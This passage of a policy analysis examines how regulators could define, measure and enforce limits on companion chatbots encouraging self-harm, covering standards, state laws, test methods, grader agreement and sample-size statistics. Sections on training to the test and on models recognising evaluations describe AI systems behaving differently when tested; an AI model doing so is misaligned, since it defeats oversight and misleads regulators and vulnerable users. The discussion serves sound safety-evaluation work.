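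This matters little when a committee is choosing the thickness of a cable. But the AI Act requires providers to reduce risks until what remains is "judged to be acceptable", and no technical fact determines what is acceptable. A committee writing a similar standard for companion chatbots might have to decide whether one response encouraging self-harm in 10,000 conversations was tolerable, or how many refusals to distressed users it would accept to prevent one. Or it might tell each company to set its own limit, which would raise Smuha's complaint again.

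Defenders of the system reply that legislators lack the expertise to write such detail and would take years to update it. They add that the standards are voluntary and that the Commission checks them before they gain legal effect. National governments and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard.

The point about expertise is strong, but the claim that standards are voluntary is weak because a firm saves so much by following one. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice also held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest required the Commission to disclose the ones in dispute, which people had previously had to buy.

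Both sides could accept a division of labour. A legislature or an accountable regulator would define encouragement of self-harm and set the acceptance limit, because expertise alone cannot settle how much risk to a child is acceptable. A standards committee would decide how many conversations to sample, how to train graders and how to report the results. Those choices also affect who passes, but other experts can check them for mistakes.

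### How US states borrow from clinicians

US states have no comparable standards for chatbots, so some of their laws refer to the standards of mental health professionals. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot Laws*, found that California, Colorado, Connecticut, Hawaii and Oregon require evidence-based methods for detecting suicidal thoughts. They think this rules out simple keyword filters. Connecticut and Oregon also require operators to draw on clinical best practices when deciding how the chatbot should respond to someone who keeps expressing such thoughts after a referral. More states borrow from clinical practice than the two that Tobey and colleagues mention, Oregon and Hawaii.

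Oregon's statute combines specific instructions with a duty that relies on professional standards. It requires a referral to 988, the national crisis line, with contact information and a link. An operator that identifies the user as under 25 may offer a youth helpline instead. Any developer can follow these instructions, but if a user continues to talk about suicide, the operator must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to establish further intervention. The statute leaves the clinical profession to define those practices. The law firm Miller Nash adds, in *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*, that operators must publish a yearly summary of how those practices inform their response.

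Colorado has tried to fill in the borrowed term. Its chatbot law did not require the attorney general to write rules, but the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains that the office believed rules would make operators' obligations clearer. The proposal of August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), defines an evidence-based method as one that researchers have validated and tested for reliability and accuracy. It names four examples:

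- The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale is a series of questions about suicidal thoughts, plans and behaviour.
- Item 9 of the Patient Health Questionnaire asks how often, over the past two weeks, thoughts of death or self-harm have troubled the patient.
- The Ask Suicide-Screening Questions are a short set of questions for patients in medical settings.
- The SAFE-T protocol guides a clinician through assessing a patient's risk and choosing a response.

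Elsewhere, the proposal gives operators varying degrees of certainty. Its provisions on age checks come closest to a safe harbour, because they list an international standard, ISO/IEC 27566, among the "generally accepted" methods. For the duty to take "reasonable measures" against emotional dependence and isolation, the proposal only lists factors that the department will consider, so an operator could do well on most of them and still be found in breach. The factors include whether the operator tested its safeguards in realistic scenarios involving minors, such as a chatbot encouraging a child to withdraw from her parents, and whether the safeguards still worked after updates.

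That has left several groups dissatisfied. *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (Wilson, 2026) reports that parents who campaigned for a stronger law object to the phrase "reasonable measures". The trade group NetChoice (2026) asked for both "flexible compliance standards" and "objective chatbot safety criteria". A safe harbour roughly provides both, with a definite list for firms that want one and freedom for the rest. The law firm Seyfarth warned in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) that the rules would create more work than the statutes suggested.

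Colorado also ran short of time but, unlike the EU, did not postpone its law. An interim draft of the rules in October kept the start date of 1 January 2027, and the attorney general's office promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjusted. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the promise does not bind future enforcement, and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. Colorado's approach protects users sooner than a postponement would, but operators have to trust the attorney general to keep to the promise.

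### When the profession has no standard for chatbots

Borrowing a standard from a profession works well when its members largely agree on good practice. US courts have traditionally let doctors' customary practice define careful treatment, but they do not let most other businesses, including tug owners, set their own standard of care. Doctors share training, licences and published guidelines. Nobody has comparable experience in supervising an AI system that talks to millions of people at once.

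In each of Colorado's four examples, someone questions a person directly or a clinician makes an assessment. A chatbot usually has to infer risk from messages the user wrote for some other reason, and evidence that a questionnaire works doesn't show that this kind of inference works. If the chatbot asked the questions itself, the user might believe she was receiving a clinical assessment, and Colorado's law forbids operators to present a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services.

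It would be better to use these tools to check the chatbot's detection method. Researchers could ask volunteers to complete the Columbia scale after a conversation and compare their answers with the chatbot's results. They would measure sensitivity (the share of people at risk whom the method flags) and specificity (the share of people not at risk whom it does not flag).

Even a good method would produce many false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million users are at risk, and the method has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent. It would detect 900 of the users at risk, but also flag 1 percent of the other 999,000, which is 9,990 people. Only about 8 percent of its 10,890 referrals would go to someone at risk.

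That may be acceptable, since an unnecessary crisis number does little harm. But Colorado's proposal would require operators to report the percentage of referred users who were at risk each year as "referral accuracy". An operator could raise this figure by referring only the most explicit cases. If it referred 100 people and 95 were at risk, it would report 95 percent accuracy despite missing 905 of the 1,000 who needed help. Operators would also have to report how they measure missed cases, but they could choose the metric. The share of at-risk users detected would be harder to measure but much more useful as a required metric.

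The borrowed tools also assess only the user. They don't help a grader decide whether a chatbot's reply encouraged self-harm, or what the chatbot should write to someone who has already ignored a crisis number. A clinician might then call a relative, arrange an appointment or stay with the patient, but a chatbot can't readily do any of these. Santos and colleagues used five sensible recommendations in their study of chatbots, but these came from four professionals and are not a standard for the profession.

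Until such a standard exists, each operator will probably hire its own clinicians, who may disagree about whether a chatbot should keep talking after a referral or end the conversation. If a case reaches court, each side will find an expert to support its position. "Clinical best practices" will then give operators about as little guidance as "reasonable measures", and disputes over it will cost more. A cautious operator might have its chatbot repeat the crisis number and end the chat, because that is easy to defend, even if the user needed to keep talking.

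The regulator could reduce this risk by asking a panel of clinicians, crisis-line staff and people who have survived a suicidal crisis to write provisional guidance, and by revising it every year as evidence came in. The guidance should be a safe harbour only where the panel largely agreed. On other matters, such as when to end a conversation, the regulator would do better to let operators try different methods and require them to publish how their users fared.

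## Measuring how often an AI system encourages self-harm

An operator with good clinical advice still has to find out how often its chatbot encourages self-harm. Testers can send the chatbot prepared messages, hold simulated conversations with it, or read what it wrote to real users. These methods can produce very different violation rates for the same model, so a law that sets a maximum rate also has to specify the method.

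| | Fixed prompts | Simulated conversations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the user's side | Experts or company staff, often working from real chats | Usually an AI model playing a character | Real users |
| Who grades | Usually an AI model, which experts may check | Usually an AI model, which experts may check | Usually an AI model, because there are so many |
| What number comes out | Share of single replies that fail | Share of replies, or of conversations, that fail | Share of replies that fail in ordinary use |
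| What it misses | Harm that builds up over many messages | Ways in which real people differ from the characters | Failures before release, and chats the operator may not read |

### Fixed prompts

In the simplest test, a tester collects messages in which a user mentions self-harm and sends each one to the chatbot. A grader checks every reply against the operational definition. Testers can compare versions of a chatbot by sending each version the same messages. They should send each message several times, since the chatbot can reply differently each time.

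OpenAI publishes results of this kind in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, reports that the model GPT-5.6 Sol broke the company's self-harm policy in 6.6 percent of test cases, and in 1.3 percent of cases in a separate set about users under 18. OpenAI explained in an earlier card that AI models grade these tests.

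Ordinary users would see failures far less often than 6.6 percent of the time, because OpenAI builds the test set from real conversations that its earlier models handled badly, and tests the model without the filters that normally surround it. The figure is useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how often distressed users receive harmful replies. It also measures breaches of OpenAI's own policy, which may not match a government's definition of encouragement.

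*Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (McBain et al., 2025) compared chatbots' answers with clinicians' judgments of risk. Thirteen clinicians rated the risk of 30 questions about suicide, and the researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude answered the questions that clinicians rated very low risk and never directly answered those rated very high risk, but they were inconsistent on the questions in between. The companies have since replaced all three models.

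Many published tests measure how a chatbot responds to a crisis, so their results belong under a separate duty rather than in the violation rate for encouraging self-harm. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a round-up from an app maker, reports that none of 29 mental health chatbots met a full standard for crisis response. A chatbot for general health questions showed its crisis banner in only four of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, describes more recent research which found that chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help.

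### Simulated conversations

A test that uses a fixed prompt can't show how the rest of the conversation would have gone. In December 2025 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published results for Claude Opus 4.5. The model responded appropriately to 98.6 percent of single messages that indicated a clear risk, but in 86 percent of test scenarios with many turns. When Anthropic had the model continue real conversations from partway through, using ones that users had shared as feedback, it responded appropriately 70 percent of the time. A model tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies in a conversation, so it has trouble correcting itself when those replies were inappropriate.

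To simulate a conversation, experts describe a character, including the character's age, troubles and willingness to talk about them. A second AI model plays the character and reacts to what the chatbot writes, so a careless reply can make the character more desperate. A grader then reads the exchange.

OpenAI's August card gives results from both kinds of test. The table shows the percentage of replies that complied with its self-harm policy.

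| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant (June update) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 84.4 | 93.7 | 93.4 |
| Fixed prompts, users under 18 | 95.8 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| Simulated conversations | 83.9 | 96.7 | 90.1 |

A regulator that looked only at fixed prompts would have concluded that the August model was about as safe as its predecessor. In simulated conversations, however, its failure rate was 9.9 percent, compared with 3.3 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm in live trials with real users, and it released the model while promising to investigate the discrepancy. The simulated users may have been unrealistically hostile, or the live trials may have been too small to detect a rare failure. The card gives no figures for the live trials that would settle the question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)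 reports that the next major model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations about self-harm.

These percentages also depend on what is counted. OpenAI reports the share of the chatbot's messages that fail. Suppose testers hold 100 conversations of ten replies each, and 10 percent of the replies fail. Those 100 failures could be spread evenly, with one in every conversation, or they could make up every reply in ten conversations and leave the other 90 with none. A rule should require counts of conversations or users as well as replies, because a parent would want to know how many children received a harmful message.

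The chatbot people use may also differ from the model underneath it. In June 2026 Anthropic found that its new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm. On its own site, claude.ai, it largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. A companion app built on the same model would not automatically get those instructions. Testers therefore need to examine the finished product, even if the developer has already tested the model.

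Later Anthropic cards report combined results for many harmful topics. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like its predecessor in multi-turn conversations, but that its answers were longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts. In September, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations. A combined score can't show that a system complies with a rule about self-harm, because an improvement on weapons or fraud could hide a decline on self-harm.

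Independent groups also run simulations. In August 2026 the nonprofit Transluce published an evaluation of 77 versions of leading models, using over 50,000 simulated conversations with more than a million messages. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised information about how people talk to their chatbots, which it used to make the simulated users more realistic. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes responded poorly to role-play and creative writing about suicide. These cases are among the hardest to define, and many companion chatbots are sold for role-play.

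VERA-MH, an open-source benchmark from the US mental health company Spring Health, focuses on suicide risk. AI models simulate users with different levels of risk, and an AI grader scores each conversation using a guide that clinicians developed. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) announced a broader benchmark that the company developed with more than 80 licensed experts. It covers everyday problems as well as emergencies. A regulator could start from benchmarks like these, but would still need to add cases in which the chatbot itself encourages harm.

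### Real conversations

An operator can also sample the replies its chatbot has already sent and have a grader judge them. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that such measurements show how common a problem is and detect changes in how people use the product, while its tests are closer to a worst case. But the operator can't take these measurements until users have already been exposed to any harmful replies.

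OpenAI has a partial solution, which it calls deployment simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the steps:

1. Staff draw a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.
2. They remove the old model's last reply from each conversation.
3. The new model writes a replacement, which no user sees.
4. An AI grader labels the replacements, and the company calculates how many in every 100,000 break each policy.

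The company forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would break its mental health policy in about 0.02 percent of replies, compared with 0.03 percent for GPT-5.5. To check the method, it simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the result with that model's actual record. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer behaviour. OpenAI warns that the AI grader may also be imprecise for rare behaviour, a particular concern for a rule about encouraging self-harm. Because the new model writes only one reply, the method can't show how the rest of the conversation would have gone.

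A rate of 0.02 percent is far lower than the 9.9 percent in the table, but the two figures concern different policies and have different denominators. Deployment simulation also counts replies about topics such as recipes and spreadsheets, where nobody would expect a mental health failure. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.05 percent of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a chatbot encouraged self-harm in 1 percent of its replies to such messages, that would be only five in every million replies overall. An operator could also halve its rate by attracting more users with unrelated requests, without changing how the chatbot responds to self-harm. The denominator should therefore be the conversations in which self-harm comes up, explicitly or by implication.

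Those conversations are hard to find because only about five in 10,000 randomly chosen messages would show signs of suicidal thoughts. Operators can use an automatic detector to find more, but it will miss the indirect hints that chatbots also miss. A regulator should also require a random sample of the conversations the detector did not flag. Otherwise, a poor detector would make the chatbot look safer than it is.

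Privacy rules also limit which conversations anyone can sample. Users who let OpenAI use their conversations may differ from those who refuse, and people who discuss suicide might be especially likely to refuse. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the June version of California's SB 1119 would have put children's accounts in a mode that deleted conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed otherwise. That would protect children from a company that wants to exploit what they confide, but auditors could not examine the conversations once they were deleted.

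### How often graders agree

These numbers all depend on graders, and experts do not always agree. Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge its models' responses in sensitive conversations agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time.

A percentage like this can be misleading, since graders sometimes agree by luck. If two graders each marked 95 percent of responses as safe, completely at random, they would still agree about 90 percent of the time. Statisticians therefore often use a corrected score, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

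(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If those graders actually agreed on 95 percent of responses, their corrected score would be only about 0.47. In *VERA-MH* (Bentley and colleagues, 2026), licensed clinicians independently rated simulated conversations, and their corrected agreement was 0.77. The benchmark's AI grader scored 0.81 against the clinicians' consensus. So a well-designed guide can produce fairly consistent verdicts, and an AI grader can apply it about as consistently as clinicians do.

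Some AI graders are more lenient than human experts. In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025), McBain and colleagues asked three chatbots to rate possible replies to suicidal patients. All three tended to rate the replies more favourably than expert suicidologists had. A lenient grader makes every operator's system look safer than it is, and testing more conversations does not correct this because its errors do not average out. A regulator should have experts check a sample of the AI grader's ratings and should publish the level of agreement alongside each test result.

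### Why deaths and injuries can't be the measure

A regulator can't learn much about an individual chatbot by counting how many users harm themselves, though this would be simpler and closer to what the public cares about.

Suicide is rare enough that chance variation can hide a large effect. The US rate is about 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year, so among a million typical users of a chatbot, about 140 would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no influence. The yearly total would usually fall between roughly 116 and 164. If the chatbot contributed to five additional deaths, researchers could not detect them from that total.

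A companion chatbot that attracts lonely or depressed people will have more deaths from self-harm among its users than a spreadsheet assistant, even if it helps most of them. Self-harm has many causes, and clinicians can't reliably predict which patients will die, so nobody can work out how many deaths to expect without the chatbot. If regulators judged operators by these deaths, operators would have a strong incentive to turn away people who are already at risk.

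The figures also arrive late. In England and Wales, a suicide enters the official statistics only after an inquest, which often takes six months or more. By then the operator may have replaced the model several times. Death certificates and hospital records do not normally mention chatbots, and no public register links them to chat logs. Many people who injure themselves never go to hospital. Investigators can examine a person's conversations after their death, as lawyers have done in several lawsuits, but those cases are not a representative sample.

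Research hasn't filled this gap. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review by Diel, Torous and colleagues of 119 papers on the harms of chatbots to mental health. They catalogued 22 types of harm, but found that it was still unclear how often problems such as sycophancy occur or how they affect users. National statistics and long-term studies could eventually show whether a rule about chatbots' words reduces injuries. That would help a government decide whether to keep the rule, but not whether a particular operator has broken it.

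### What California will count

Starting in July 2027, California's SB 243 will require chatbot operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, but not their violation rates. Operators must also describe their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts and for preventing the chatbot from producing responses about suicide. The reports must not identify users, and the office must publish the data, according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

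The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. It could rise because an operator has more users, more of them are in distress, or its detector has improved, and it could fall because the detector has stopped working. The law doesn't require operators to report how many users or conversations they have, so readers can't calculate a rate from the reports alone.

Earlier drafts of SB 243 would also have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts among users, and how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide. Legislators removed both counts before the bill passed. The first would have let the public compare detections with referrals. The second came closer to measuring the chatbot's conduct, but it had a serious flaw, because it would have counted a chatbot that asked about suicide in order to help the same as one that suggested suicide to a user who showed no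 distress. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a common method for helping people in crisis, called Question, Persuade, Refer, which begins by asking directly whether the person is thinking of hurting themselves.

A more useful report would give the number of conversations in which self-harm came up, the number the operator sampled, and the number graders judged to encourage self-harm. These figures contain no more personal information than the number of referrals does.

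### Training to the test

Once a score determines whether a company may sell its chatbot, the company will try to raise the score. This is harmless if it makes the chatbot safer in general. But a developer can also train the model on the test messages, or on close imitations of them. The model may then answer those correctly but still fail when a real user uses different words.

OpenAI's scores will probably rise faster than safety does, even if nobody cheats. The company introduced its current fixed prompts because models had come close to the maximum score on the previous set. It built them around the failures of its existing models, which are the failures its engineers have most reason to fix. OpenAI also writes that its simulated conversations have "enabled continued improvements in safety performance", so it uses the same kind of test to improve its models and to report on them, which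 is sensible engineering.

Testers can limit the problem by keeping some cases secret. MLCommons publishes practice prompts for AILuminate but uses hidden ones for official results. OpenAI says that when it tested GPT-6 Astra against attempts to bypass its safeguards, half of the attacks came from an AI attacker that it had not used to generate training data. A similar split would work for self-harm. If a chatbot did much better on published cases than on new cases of equal difficulty, its developer had probably trained it too narrowly. The regulator would have to replace the secret cases regularly, because an operator can find them in its own logs after the first test.

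### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Hidden questions don't help if a product can detect that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars could. US regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, where cars ran on rollers through a standard sequence of speeds, and Volkswagen's cars passed. In the spring of 2013, researchers from West Virginia University drove diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. They reported in May 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times the limit.

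The US Environmental Protection Agency announced the explanation in September 2015. Software in the cars monitored signals such as speed, steering wheel position and how long the engine had been running. When a car is tested on rollers, its wheels turn but the steering wheel hardly moves. When the software detected this pattern, it turned the emission controls fully on, and on the road it reduced them. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software, and it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

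The emissions limit was precise, and the laboratory measured emissions accurately, but only under conditions that a car's software could detect. The European Union later added a test on real roads.

### When a model suspects a test

A chatbot operator could copy Volkswagen by giving safer answers to accounts it knows belong to testers. A language model may also recognise a test without anyone programming it to. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported an example in *How AI Systems Are Becoming Harder to Monitor* (December 2026). In 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

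That figure does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, and neither necessarily changes its answer. The 96 percent is also not a reliable estimate for self-harm tests, because alignment evaluations often use elaborate scenarios that tempt a model to break a rule, whereas a short message from an unhappy teenager contains fewer clues that it is a test.

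The finding makes a good score weaker evidence. If a model can usually tell when someone is testing it, a regulator needs some reason to believe that it would behave the same way with a real user. Models are most likely to detect a test in simulated conversations, which are long and have an AI model writing the user's side. A model that suspects a test could also score worse than it should, because it might take a distressed user for a fictional character and apply the looser rules it follows for stories.

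Replaying real material reduces the clues that a model is being tested but doesn't remove them. When OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra redo coding tasks from its own staff, the model's written reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 8.83 percent of cases, compared with 0.75 percent in the original work, which several models had done. OpenAI then checked whether this awareness explained why a related model, GPT-6 Sol, had 36 percent fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When it excluded every task in which any of the three models had mentioned an evaluation, the reduction was still about 37 percent. A regulator could ask for the same comparison in self-harm tests, but it would miss cases where a model notices the test without mentioning it in writing.

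### Unannounced tests and real use

A regulator can test without warning so that the operator cannot prepare. Its staff would open ordinary accounts, use the public app on ordinary phones, and spread their conversations over several weeks, with small talk in between. Common Sense Media and the Stanford psychiatrists similarly used teenage test accounts, so they examined the product a teenager would get, including its filters and system prompt.

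Unannounced tests are slow, and operators may unintentionally obstruct them. An age check could stop an adult tester from posing as a 14-year-old, and a company might close a tester's account for repeatedly mentioning self-harm. A law would have to authorise the regulator to create realistic test identities, and protect outside researchers who break an operator's terms of service to run these tests. Even if the operator doesn't know about a test, the model could still detect it from the text if the tester's character is unconvincing, so testers should base their characters on real conversations, with users' permission.

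Only sampling conversations from real use fully avoids the problem of a system recognising that it is being tested. But the operator holds the records, so the regulator should choose the sample itself, for example by picking random times and requiring the operator to hand over every conversation about self-harm from those minutes. Independent graders could read the conversations on the operator's premises, after software had removed names and other identifying details. Some users would still object to strangers reading what they wrote in a crisis, so the law should require that users be told in advance that this may happen and that samples be kept small.

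The two kinds of measurement are most useful together. Developers deliberately make their tests harder than ordinary use, so a chatbot should normally do worse in a test than with real users who raise self-harm. If it does better in announced tests, the regulator has reason to investigate, just as there was when the West Virginia researchers found that cars polluted more on the road than in official tests.

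## Setting a numerical limit and showing that it has been met

A regulator with trustworthy measurements still has to choose an acceptance limit and decide what evidence would show that a chatbot meets it. Suppose 100,000 people raise self-harm with a companion chatbot each week, in two conversations each, and the chatbot writes 20 replies in each conversation. Every week, 200 of its replies encourage self-harm, each to a different user. The legislature has set the limit at one in 10,000, but has not specified whether that means replies, conversations or users.

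### Choosing the unit

| Unit | Violations | Out of | Rate | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 200 | 4,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | Yes |
| Conversation | 200 | 200,000 | 1 in 1,000 | No |
| User in a week | 200 | 100,000 | 1 in 500 | No |

The operator's claim that its chatbot is twice as safe as the law requires and a parents' group's claim that it exceeds the limit twentyfold can both be true. The chatbot looks even worse over longer periods. If each week carried the same risk, someone who raised self-harm every week for a year would have about a one in ten chance of receiving at least one reply that encouraged it. The chatbot would fail every week if the unit were a week of operation.

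Real figures also depend on whether they count users or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while 0.05 percent of messages contained explicit or implicit signs. The user figure is three times the message figure, and the gap would probably be wider if both counted the same signs.

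For tests before release, the conversation is the best unit. Testers can count conversations easily, and one reply that urges a user to self-harm is a serious failure even if the other 19 in the conversation are harmless. But the law has to define where a conversation ends. If the operator closed every conversation after five replies, it would have 800,000 conversations a week instead of 200,000, and its rate would fall to one in 4,000 even though users received the same replies. The law could prevent this by counting everything a user and the chatbot write in one day as a single conversation.

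Some failures are visible only when several conversations are read together. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that warning signs in one conversation can change the meaning of an innocent-looking request in another. The company now has a model write short, temporary notes about these signs for ChatGPT to use later. It reports that safe responses improved by 39 percent in tests of suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations. A regulator that counts failures only within single conversations would miss these cases, so it should also require operators to report how many users each month received encouragement to harm themselves.

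### How many clean conversations it takes

If a chatbot's true violation rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent conversations contain no violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of *p* with 95 percent confidence, testers need enough conversations to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if *n* conversations contain no violation, the 95 percent upper bound on the violation rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, an operator therefore needs about 30,000 conversations without a violation.

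Existing tests are much smaller. AILuminate has 1,000 prompts for each category of hazard, according to Ghosh and colleagues. A chatbot that answered all 1,000 self-harm prompts without a violation could still have a violation rate of three in 1,000, which is 30 times the limit. The invented chatbot, which fails in one conversation in 1,000, would have about a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 conversations without a violation.

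A small test can still show that something doesn't work. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's, and received no parental alerts. If alerts worked half the time, independently on each account, twelve accounts in a row would fail in only about one in 4,000 such tests.

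If testers find one violation, the operator needs a sample of about 47,000 conversations to show that it meets the limit. If they find two, it needs about 63,000. The rule should fix the sample size in advance and require operators to report every test. Otherwise, an operator whose rate was exactly one in 10,000 could repeat the 30,000-conversation test until it found no violations. It would have a 5 percent chance of this each time, and a 64 percent chance of it happening at least once in 20 attempts.

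The test is also hard to pass, even for chatbots that meet the limit. A chatbot with a true rate of one violation in 20,000 conversations, half the limit, would have only a 22 percent chance of completing 30,000 conversations without a violation. To have a 90 percent chance, it would need a rate of about one in 285,000. A regulator that finds this too harsh can require a larger sample and allow a few violations in it.

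### Why 30,000 conversations may count as 5,000

The rule of three assumes that conversations are independent, so that the result of one gives no information about the result of another. Tests rarely meet this assumption, because testers reuse simulated users. Suppose they create 300 simulated users and run 100 conversations with each. If one simulated user triggers a flaw in the chatbot, many of that user's conversations may fail, and if none of them triggers it, all 30,000 conversations will miss it.

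Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of conversations per character and *r* measures how alike the results of those conversations are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 100 conversations per character and an *r* of only 0.05, the divisor is 5.95. The 30,000 conversations then provide about as much evidence as 5,000 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to six in 10,000. Testers would learn more by creating more characters than by running more conversations with the same ones.

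Test conversations may also differ from real ones. OpenAI deliberately makes its tests harder than ordinary use, but other tests may be too easy. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that experts designed its prompts to be clear-cut and easy to interpret. Messages from people in distress are often less clear.

If testers know how common each kind of conversation is in real use, they can weight the test results to match. For example, if role-play made up half of the test but only 5 percent of real conversations about self-harm, they would count each role-play result a tenth as much as in an unweighted average. Weighting doesn't help with kinds of conversation that the testers never thought to include.

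### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Reading 30,000 conversations at five minutes each would take people 2,500 hours, so an AI grader usually assesses most of them. Its accuracy depends on its sensitivity (the share of violating conversations it flags) and its specificity (the share of acceptable conversations it does not flag).

Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent, and it reads 100,000 of the invented chatbot's conversations. The true violation rate is 0.1 percent, so 100 of those conversations encourage self-harm.

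- The grader flags 90 of the 100 violations.
- It also flags 1 percent of the 99,900 acceptable conversations, which is 999.
- The measured rate is 1,089 in 100,000, or about 1.1 percent.

The measured rate is 11 times the true rate, and 92 percent of the flagged conversations are false alarms. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and they correct for it with this formula:

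true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 ÷ 0.89 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent, which is the true rate.

The formula is reliable only if the regulator knows the grader's specificity very precisely. If the regulator used 99.1 percent instead of 99, the corrected rate would double to 0.2 percent. If it used 98.9 percent, the corrected rate would be below zero, which is impossible. A small error in the specificity could reverse the verdict, because a chatbot that just met the limit of one in 10,000 would have a measured rate of about 1.01 percent, compared with 1.09 percent for the invented chatbot, whose true rate is ten times the limit.

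Making the grader less sensitive would reduce false alarms but miss more violations. OpenAI describes the same trade-off in finding unsafe conversations, and accepts some false alarms to detect a useful share of them. Ghosh and colleagues designed AILuminate's automatic evaluator to miss as few violations as possible, and report that it has a high rate of false alarms as a result. They consider evaluator error the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, and a system's margin of error can span more than one grade.

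The best solution is for experts to read every conversation the AI grader flags. In the example, they would read 1,089 conversations in about 90 hours and confirm 90 violations. Dividing those 90 by the grader's sensitivity of 90 percent gives an estimate of 100 violations in total. The regulator can check the sensitivity by mixing in conversations that experts have already judged to be violations and counting how many the grader flags. Because experts also disagree, several should judge each doubtful case. MLCommons had three people label each response in the data it used to train its evaluator, and used the majority label.

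The test of 30,000 clean conversations also needs this review. With a specificity of 99 percent, the grader would wrongly flag about 300 conversations even if the chatbot made no violations, so the test has to count only violations that experts confirm. Because the grader misses one violation in ten, the operator would need about 33,000 conversations instead of 30,000.

### One in 10,000 at the scale of ChatGPT

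In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. A limit of one in 10,000 would permit 120 of them to receive encouragement each week. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the number of weekly users at more than 900 million. If the share of users showing these signs has not changed, the same limit would now permit 135 cases a week, or about 7,000 a year.

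On an app where 20,000 people a week raised suicide, the same limit would permit two cases a week. It seems better to apply one rate to all services than to set a stricter one for large services. A distressed user's risk depends on the rate, not on the size of the service, so a weaker limit for small apps would leave their users less protected. Because a single flaw in a large service reaches so many people, it also seems better to require large operators, which can afford it, to test more often and examine more real conversations.

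### Four ways to choose the limit

A regulator can set an absolute rate, require a chatbot to be no worse than a reference system, compare it with a competent human, or require the lowest practicable rate. Whether the hypothetical chatbot passes can depend on which of these the regulator chooses.

| Basis for the limit | Result for a chatbot that fails in 1 conversation in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Absolute rate of 1 in 10,000 | Fails by a factor of ten |
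| Reference system (AILuminate's grades) | "Excellent", if it fails equally often on AILuminate's prompts |
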